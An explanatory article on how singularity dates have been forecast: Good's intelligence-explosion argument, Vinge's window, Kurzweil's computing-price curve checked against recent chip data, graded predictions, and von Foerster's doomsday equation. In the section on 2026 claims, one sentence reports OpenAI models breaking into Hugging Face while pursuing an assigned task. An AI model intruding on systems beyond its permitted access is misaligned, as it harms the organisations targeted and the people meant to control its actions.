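# Forecasts of when a technological singularity will occur: methods and evidence

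## What a singularity forecast predicts

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for present-day humans to foresee, usually because machines smarter than people are inventing the new technology. People have put dates on it, or on something close to it, since 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population data with a formula that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The best-known date is 2045, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Other forecasts range from the end of the twentieth century to the middle of the twenty-first, and during 2026 several technology industry leaders declared that it had already begun. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast technology is advancing, but a fair amount of the spread comes from forecasters using the same name for different events.

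### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit in magnitude as x approaches 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend. He recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Ulam gave this only one sentence, in a passage about how von Neumann talked, with no date or mechanism, and left it unclear which of them chose the word. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

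The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the mechanism. He had described it as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and Alan Turing had already expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
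2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and the repetition would produce an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 needs the further premise that each gain in intelligence makes possible another gain at least as large. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, the machines will keep improving, but more and more slowly.

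The argument doesn't imply a particular year. Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but one can't conclude much about the argument from that, because forecasts made at slightly better than even odds are often wrong. The loop also doesn't require a machine as capable as the one Good described. A machine that was superb at designing AI and hopeless at everything else would be enough to start it, which is one reason some later forecasters estimate when AI research will be automated instead.

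Vinge tied the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which he thought might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from intimate links between people and computers, or from biology. All but the biological route depended largely on better hardware, so he based his date mainly on the hardware trend and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making that claim for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with a little over four years left.

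Vinge acknowledged that the hardware estimate was uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it, and another minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the gap could be a factor of ten billion. If the second minority were right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. He thus named in advance an observation that would count against his forecast.

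### Three meanings and the evidence for each

People had come to use the word "singularity" in enough different ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted its users into three schools. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim, and observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict.

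The accelerating-change school holds that technological progress speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. In the strong version of this view, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Such a forecast needs a long data series and a reason to expect the trend to continue. It also needs a threshold, because a trend in the price of computing can't be used to date the arrival of thinking machines without an estimate of how much computing thinking requires.

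Vinge used "singularity" to mean an event horizon, a point after which people can no longer predict what happens because something smarter than they are is making the decisions. Similarly, nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does, although a spectator who can't guess the next move can still predict who will win. The relevant evidence is about when machines overtake people in general ability and whether forecasts that used to work then stop working. Growth curves don't bear on Vinge's claim directly.

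For an intelligence explosion, the evidence has to be about feedback. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Forecasting its date requires knowing how much of AI research machines can do and how much progress additional research produces. The date also depends on which feedback loop is meant. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes several. Better software alone might be enough, or the process might also need AI to improve chip technology, or even chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, and chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. A forecaster who thinks software alone is enough can therefore defend an earlier date than one who thinks factories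 are necessary, even if they agree about everything else.

The conflict arises when someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI in order to describe 2099. This can't be done if there is an event horizon, and if there is an intelligence explosion, progress will be faster than the old curve predicts. Vinge avoids the conflict because he used the hardware trend only to estimate when the event would arrive. Kurzweil's dates are more open to this objection because he puts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so sixteen years of his forecast come after human-level AI.

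### Events that stand in for the singularity

Most forecasters predict the date of an event more definite than the singularity itself, because it is hard to observe when change has become "too fast to foresee". Some of these events are much closer to a singularity than others.

- An automated coder is an AI able to take over all the programming at a company that develops AI. This is the furthest from a singularity. Programming is only one input to AI research, and people would still be choosing the experiments and paying for the computers.
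- AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though definitions differ. Research is intellectual work, so AGI would be enough to close Good's loop. Whether an explosion followed would then depend on how quickly the remaining improvements got harder.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the event in the surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, whose 2023 round gave it a 50% chance by 2047. It means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That takes in physical work and cost, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way before HLMI arrives. A late date for HLMI is compatible with an early singularity.
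- Explosive economic growth usually means world output growing by 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. This would be a consequence of a singularity, and perhaps a delayed one, since factories and power stations take time to build.

Forecasters don't agree on the order of these events either. In slides from 2026, the economist Anton Korinek treats the moment when models can train better successors as the tipping point, and says AGI and a singularity may soon follow. Someone who thinks only an AGI could train a better successor would put AGI first.

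### Three shapes of growth

Almost every method of dating a singularity assumes that growth follows a particular curve, and these curves differ in whether and how the doubling time changes.

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time. If it starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2 after ten years, 4 after twenty and 1,024 after a century. Because no year on the curve is special, a forecaster can only get a date from it by choosing a threshold on other grounds.

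Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks towards zero. For example, a quantity equal to 100/(100 − *t*) after *t* years starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5, so its first three doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. The full series of doubling times adds up to 100 years, and the formula becomes infinite in year 100. The doublings get faster because the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity: it is 1% a year at the start, 2% once the quantity has doubled and 4% once it has doubled again. The curve therefore gives a date without any outside threshold, but since no real population or economy becomes infinite, the formula must fail before that date.

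Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the quantity starts at 1, growing at first almost as fast as in the exponential example, which doubles every ten years. The first doubling takes 10.1 years, the fourth takes 11.3, and the sixth, from 32 to 64, takes 19.2. A seventh is impossible because it would exceed the ceiling. After thirty years the quantity is 7.5, compared with 8 for the pure exponential, and ordinary noise in the data could easily hide that difference.

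### Medians and conditions

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and reports the median, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A median of 2045 is compatible with a 10% chance by 2030 and a 25% chance that the event never happens. Vinge's 25-year window doesn't give a median, because he never said how surprised he would be by a date outside it or where within it the event was most likely.

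Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they hold only if something else does. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. The unconditional probability of AGI by 2060 is then half of 70%, or 35%, and the unconditional median is later than 2060. Readers who overlook the condition will overestimate the probability the forecaster gives to AGI by 2060. Sometimes the condition is that a trend continues. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that the computing power for human-level AI would be available before 2010 if hardware kept improving at the same rate.

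### The claims of 2026 that it has begun

Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2026 that the world had entered the singularity, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar claim in a July interview, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that humanity is "now, like, in the singularity". He expects a gradual transition along "one crazy exponential", with no single tipping point.

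Stripe, the payments company run by the brothers Patrick and John Collison, told investors in an August letter that 1 January had marked the "beginning of the singularity". Primack and Lawler obtained the letter and reported it in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026). Patrick Collison was already counting from that day on 29 April, when he opened a conference by saying it was "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026).

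On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more guarded, saying humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity".

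All of these people have a financial stake in AI. Critics made this point about Altman in Antena 3's *Sam Altman, șeful OpenAI, spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea”*, and TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* mentioned Clark's lecture alongside press reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Their stake is a good reason to want a test that doesn't rely on their judgement, though it doesn't make them wrong.

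The Collisons' claim is the easiest to check because it is the most modest. According to Free Press Journal, they conceded that the word "singularity" is vague and perhaps overused. They used it to mean a break in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people start firms. Official business registers would show whether that rise extends beyond Stripe's customers and whether it lasts. If the rise fades within a year or two, the claim was wrong. A lasting rise would show that something changed around the start of 2026, which is well short of a singularity in any of Yudkowsky's strong senses. Growth can still be exponential after a single upward break, so to show more, they would need doubling times that keep shrinking.

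In May, Clark had described a more specific test, which was whether an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involved. He gave this a 30% chance of happening by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). So five months before he announced that the singularity was here, he saw roughly a 40% chance that this event would not occur before 2029. He may have changed his mind over the summer, but more likely he was using the word for something weaker in October. His lecture fits that reading, since he described AI helping researchers make discoveries, which improve technology and infrastructure, which in turn allow better AI. He also said that AI remains under human control, as TVN24 reported. That is hard to reconcile with the wire account in Report's *AI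 rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), where a singularity means AI development outpacing human control.

His economic scenario doesn't settle the matter either. In an Anthropic model, US output grows from $30.77 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, assuming the technology keeps improving. That is a little over 9% a year for four years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is still less than a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

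Altman's version is the hardest to test. If the singularity is a smooth exponential without a tipping point, no measurement could show whether it has begun. Vinge's standard is more demanding, since he held that progress without superhuman intelligence would be only a "glut of technical riches", not a singularity. Khaleej Times cautioned that Altman's remark does not confirm that OpenAI has AGI, and cited researchers who say that current models still depend on human-created objectives, computing infrastructure and training methods. Those dependencies are observable, and Altman's case would be much stronger if they disappeared.

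An objection reported by Antena 3 does not weaken Altman's claim. An expert argued that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July were pursuing a narrow assigned task, and so were no proof of a singularity. The expert may well be right, but Altman had not mentioned the break-in during the interview.

The table gives the main dated forecasts with the event each forecaster had in mind.

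| Who | Made | Event | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | Population formula becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Hyperbolic curve through population data |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Personal judgement |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power for human-level AI | Before 2010 | Brain estimate plus hardware trend |
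| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Mainly hardware trend |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI; singularity | 2029; 2045 | Falling price of computing |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 (50% chance) | Pooled answers of AI researchers |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains a better successor unaided | About 60% by end of 2028 | Mainly benchmark trends |
| Collison brothers | 2026 | Break in long-term trends | 1 January 2026 | Business data, including new firms |

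## The case from the falling price of computing

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil expected machines to pass routinely for human by 2029. In 2005 he forecast the singularity for 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Both forecasts rest on one measurement, the amount of calculation that 1,000 dollars buys, and on a theory of why that amount should grow faster and faster. The theory deserves careful consideration because it offers an answer to the usual objection to trend forecasts, that every exponential trend ends.

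### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology grows exponentially because people use each generation of it to make the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers built with the previous ones. Kurzweil traces the same pattern back through biological evolution, but the forecast depends only on the part about computers.

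Each technique improves along an S-curve and eventually levels off. According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, when one method stalls, engineers develop another, which starts its own S-curve roughly where the last one stopped. Computing as a whole can therefore keep improving exponentially even though each method levels off. By 2001 it had made four such transitions, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

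Critics compare exponential technological growth to the growth of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technological growth draws on a stock of tools and ideas, which growth enlarges. He accepts that physics sets a limit, which *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) put at around 10⁴² calculations per second for a one-kilogram computer that gives off little heat. His date for the singularity requires $1,000 of hardware to reach only 10²⁶. Critics therefore have to argue that engineers will stall far below the limit, even though by 2001 they had sustained exponential growth in computing for a century.

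The law extends beyond computers. Early critics of the human genome project calculated that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speeds of the time, but the fifteen-year project finished slightly early. Kurzweil also thinks the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which is the source of his much-quoted "twenty thousand years of progress" in the twenty-first century. If each decade runs at the rate it ends with, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure is hard to interpret because there is no unit for measuring progress. His chart of historical milestones, which the physicist Theodore Modis disputes, has the same problem. The 2045 date doesn't depend on either the figure or the chart.

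### A century of prices

Kurzweil's date depends on how many instructions per second a computer delivers per 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation. He plotted this for 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 and 1900 US censuses. He preferred this measure to counting transistors because it also reflects improvements in design, such as having many processors work in parallel.

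Kurzweil plotted the amount of computing a dollar bought on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and got a line that bends upwards. The amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

He explains the bend with two feedback loops. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* increases at a rate proportional to *V*, because better computers help people learn how to build better ones. Together, these assumptions make *W* grow exponentially. In the second loop, people spend more on computing as it gets more useful, and he assumes that this budget also grows exponentially.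 With more machines at work, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the budget times *V*. The percentage growth rate of *W* therefore rises in proportion to the budget, and the doubling time shrinks by the same fraction every year.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that power is proportional to knowledge. If power rose only with the square root of knowledge, because each improvement was harder to find than the last, the first loop would make power grow linearly rather than exponentially. Kurzweil thinks proportionality is if anything too cautious, since separate innovations multiply each other's effects. The twentieth-century record supports him, since growth was clearly far from linear, but the model gives no independent reason to think the proportionality will last.

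On the curve he fitted to the data, 1,000 dollars buys 10^(6 × 3.4ˣ − 11) calculations per second, where *x* is the number of centuries since 1900. The formula gives the following values.

| Start of year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |
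| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 months |

Kurzweil's curve, unlike a hyperbolic one, never becomes infinite. He says growth at the singularity will merely look infinite to people who can't keep up with it. He therefore still needs to choose thresholds to get his dates.

### How he gets 2029

The threshold for Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is the computing capacity of the human brain. He puts it at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, one of several competing estimates, and in 2005 he expected 1,000 dollars to buy that much computing power by around 2020. In his 2001 essay, he used a figure twice as high and arrived at 2023. Up to this point, he is extrapolating the trend in computing prices.

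That leaves a gap of about nine years, which the curve doesn't explain. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", and he has never claimed that a fast enough computer would be intelligent. He expected the missing software to come from studying the brain. Scanners would improve exponentially, like the rest of information technology, and neuroscientists would turn the scans into working models of one brain region after another. By the mid-2020s they would have a usable model of the whole brain. By 2029 machines would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. The 2029 date therefore combines a hardware forecast with a guess about the speed of neuroscience, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later attacked that guess.

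Kurzweil has set different standards for his 2029 prediction. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California site, quotes him as expecting an AI able to "do everything that any human being can do". That is a much higher standard than passing a Turing test, so anyone judging the prediction in 2029 will need to decide which standard to apply.

### How he gets 2045

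The derivation of 2045 takes up about a page of Kurzweil's 2005 book.

1. In the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. This extends the price curve.
2. The world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, up from 100 billion in 2005. This extends a spending trend. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of 1,000 dollars, so the machines made in one year will add up to 10²⁶ calculations per second.
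3. Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ calculations per second each also come to 10²⁶. This is an estimate of human capacity, and it means that each year's new machines will match the whole of humanity in the early 2030s.
4. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶. This extends the price curve again. With spending still at a trillion dollars, a year's machines will total 10³⁵, a billion times the human figure.
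5. A billionfold expansion is profound enough to count as the singularity. This is a choice.

Kurzweil rejects the early 2030s as a date because he doesn't think matching humanity is yet "a profound expansion of our intelligence". That's reasonable, but the choice of a billionfold expansion, rather than a thousandfold or trillionfold one, doesn't follow from the curve. He could reply that the choice hardly matters, since he says that an error of orders of magnitude in his brain estimate would move the prediction by relatively few years. A threshold 1,000 times higher, a trillionfold expansion, would take ten more doublings. On his 2001 formula, where doublings keep getting quicker, they would take a little over six years and move the date from 2045 to about 2051. If the doubling time stayed at one year, the date would be 2055.

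This insensitivity is the method's best feature, but it also makes the choice of threshold easy to overlook. In a 2024 interview, Kurzweil spoke of expanding intelligence a millionfold by 2045, a thousandth of the figure in the book. He may have been speaking loosely. If he meant the same quantity, the lower threshold should have made the date about seven years earlier on his own curve, but he kept it at 2045.

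The growth between steps 1 and 4 is also faster than the 2001 formula allows. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years requires a doubling every five months, while the formula takes almost 23 years. The discrepancy probably comes from a second figure that Kurzweil gives for the early 2030s, when he thinks 1,000 dollars could buy 10²⁰ if one counts special-purpose chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet. Starting from 10²⁰, the pace is close to the formula's. Kurzweil seems to rely on this higher figure to reach a billion times parity with humanity by 2045, although the lower one is what gives parity in the early 2030s.

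### The curve against recent hardware

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power a dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, using sales and prices for 24 chips. To compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths, Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits each one handles. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. If one 8-bit operation counts as one of Kurzweil's calculations, 1,000 dollars bought 1.75 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

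The 2001 formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for that moment, so the hardware falls short by a factor of about 600. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would cut the gap by a little under half. Counting 8-bit operations already favours the forecast somewhat. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit calculations, which cost more, although it notes that AI training usually runs at lower precision. Kurzweil said that his projections from 2000 onwards assume the cheap, simple calculations used in neural networks, so 8-bit operations are probably about the right measure. Even the best-value chip in Epoch's data, a Google processor, falls short by a factor of about 240.

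The doubling time is stronger evidence against the theory than the level is, because it seems to have grown since 2001, although under the theory it should have shrunk. According to Epoch, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year over three years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Under the formula, the doubling time should be less than eleven months. Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. But Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years.

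Some of this reflects profits more than technology. Most of the money went to Nvidia, which charges high margins, while Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made. If competition reduced Nvidia's margins, average computing per dollar would jump, but that one-time gain wouldn't permanently shorten the doubling time. Kurzweil was right to expect growth to continue past 2019, though the chips are still silicon.

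The shortfall does little to weaken the 2029 forecast. A brain's worth of computing for 1,000 dollars is now projected for around the end of 2035 instead of 2020, but an AI developer can spend more than 1,000 dollars. At late-2025 prices, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, cost about 57,000 dollars. If that estimate is anywhere near right, hardware stopped being the obstacle some time ago, and the 2029 forecast depends on software.

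The price trend seriously weakens the case for Kurzweil's 2045 date, which requires the machines made that year to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Starting from the price of late 2025, with computing per dollar doubling every 1.7 years and his trillion dollars of annual spending, they would have about six times the capacity of all human brains. Across Epoch's full interval for the growth rate, the multiple ranges from 0.7 to 35. Computing would reach the price he expected for the mid-2040s in around 2092, and raising the threshold by a factor of 1,000 would add another 17 years.

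More spending can't close a gap of that size. Epoch's quarterly figures for AI chips add up to about 39 billion dollars in 2023 and 196 billion in 2025, so a trillion a year by 2030 looks quite possible. But even the early-2030s milestone, when the machines made in one year match humanity's computing power, would cost about 35 trillion dollars in 2032 at the current rate of improvement, more than the United States produces in a year.

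Kurzweil's defenders can make a better reply by pointing to software. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year, far more than hardware alone could account for. If the cost of intelligence is the right measure, rather than the cost of arithmetic, progress is ahead of Kurzweil's curve. This may well be right, but it is a different argument. Kurzweil's price series impressed people because it covered a century and five technologies, while the record for benchmark prices covers only a few years and one technology. Nobody knows how many more tenfold cuts are possible.

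### How his earlier predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book listed many predictions for 2009 and 2019, which makes him one of the few futurists whose record other people can check. In his own assessments of the 2009 predictions, he counted 102 of 108 (94%) as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sought an independent assessment of the 2009 list. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split it into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer rated all 172. The volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

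Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements. This time 34 volunteers returned 3,078 ratings, and the result was much worse.

| Grading | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | Himself | 86–94% | 6–14% |
| 2009, Armstrong | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia | Online volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

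The 2019 percentages come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, which reports 52% as outright "false". The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all rated false and all about virtual reality or lifelike telepresence. The statement they rated truest was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

These grades don't show that Kurzweil is a bad forecaster. Many of the statements were specific, and Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, though he had no baseline to prove it. The graders were readers of a rationalist website, and a strict reader can fail a prediction for being two years early. The statements also aren't independent, since a single mistake about display technology can make a dozen of them wrong. But the grades do rule out using Kurzweil's own score of 86% or more as a reason to trust his 2045 forecast. They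 also suggest that he does worse at longer range, and 2045 was forty years away when he chose it, though the 2019 predictions were bolder as well as further off.

His misses are mostly from expecting things too soon. Some readers of the gradings think he is right about what will happen but roughly ten years early, and others think that everything takes twice as long as he expects. For his 2005 forecast of 2045, the first correction gives 2055 and the second gives 2085. Grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039 would help to show which correction is more accurate.

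Which predictions Kurzweil got wrong may matter more than his average accuracy. In 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* reviewed his predictions for 2019 and noticed that he had done badly on hardware and biology but rather well on software, including speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks, some of which had only just come true. If that pattern holds, his record supports his forecast for 2029, which is now mainly about software, more than his forecast of a singularity in 2045. The 2045 forecast has people merging with their machines, which would require the kinds of hardware and biology that he has tended to expect too early.

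## The case from the growth of population and output

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, so a forecast based on one doesn't need a threshold like Kurzweil's. World population followed such a curve closely for at least two centuries, and forecasters working from this longer record have arrived at 2026, 2047 and 2052. Their theory is that growth speeds up because more people have more ideas, and more ideas support more people. The earliest of these dates, 13 November 2026, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, so this argument, unlike Kurzweil's, has been fully tested.

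### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the simplest model. A population of *N* people grows by *aN* a year, where *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food. The population then follows an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate against nature more effectively, so *a* might rise with *N*.

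They supposed that *a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to estimate from data. The rest is calculus:

1. The population grows at d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*).
2. Dividing by the power of *N* and integrating gives *kN*^(−1/*k*) = *a*₀(*t*₀ − *t*), where *t*₀ is a constant of integration.
3. Solving for *N* gives *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, where *K* = (*k*/*a*₀)^*k*.

As *t* approaches *t*₀, the denominator goes to zero and the population goes to infinity. The paper calls *t*₀ "doomsday". If *k* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population.

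Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the three constants by least squares to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They got *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5, *k* = 0.990 and *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. Because *k* is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until *t*₀ gives a rough population for any earlier year.

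The doubling time is also a fixed fraction of the years left before the predicted date. Under the paper's equation, that fraction is 1 − 2^(−1/*k*), or 0.503, but the paper gives 0.445, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. With the correct figure, the population of 1960 should have doubled in about 34 years, then in another 17, and then in another 8.

The precision of the date was partly a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value falls in the middle of that November, but the error range runs from 2021 to 2032, so the authors could have defended any day in that range. Even that range is probably too narrow, because it covers only the scatter around the curve and assumes the curve has the right shape. The tutorial *End of the world in 2026?*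 notes that a doomsday around 2100 with *k* = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. That fit was made by eye with data from a different source, but it shows how a small change in the exponent can move the date by decades.

### How the population left the curve

The table compares the formula with later counts. The counts up to 2020 are United Nations figures from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*, and the 2026 projection comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

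| Year | Formula, 1 January (billions) | Count, mid-year (billions) | Formula's growth over next ten years | Actual growth over next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 17% | 22% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 21% | 20% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 27% | 19% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 37% | 15% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 58% | 14% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 143% | 12% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | | |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | | |

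For three decades, the world's population was larger than the hyperbolic formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the forecast in *Science* this October and writes that the formula consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes him on this. The population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed.

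The growth rates in the last two columns show the formula failing earlier than the population levels do. In the mid-1960s the population was growing by 2.1% a year, according to World Bank figures in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, while the formula required only about 1.6%. Actual growth dropped below the required rate some time in the 1970s, and the gap has widened in every decade since. Because of the faster growth in the 1960s, the population still stayed above the formula's level for almost twenty years after that drop. A hyperbolic forecast can therefore look accurate long after the process behind it has stopped, so the growth rate is a much better check than the level.

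The forecast fails even at the late end of its error range. With *t*₀ set to 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives a world population of about 15 billion in 2020.

Von Foerster and his coauthors mainly failed to foresee that parents would have fewer children. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), Cohen says the growth rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, so von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The economic demographer Dean Spears says in the same article that the boom happened mainly because sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs kept more children alive. Death rates can only fall so far, and parents whose children mostly survive tend to have fewer of them.

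The curve would have failed even without that change. It required the population to be growing by 4% a year by 2002 and 14% by 2020, and about 4% is the fastest that any country's population has grown through births alone.

It is disputed whether von Foerster was really forecasting. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it has for two millennia. Time (1960) reported that he did not believe the literal prediction and wanted to draw attention to the need for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by, for example, taxing families with more than two children. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that its real lesson was that induction fails for systems that regulate themselves.

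However, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the authors defended their mathematics and conclusions with some spirit when demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". They probably took the equation seriously as a description of the past but never expected population to follow it to its end date. They had called for cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and it is now slightly below half.

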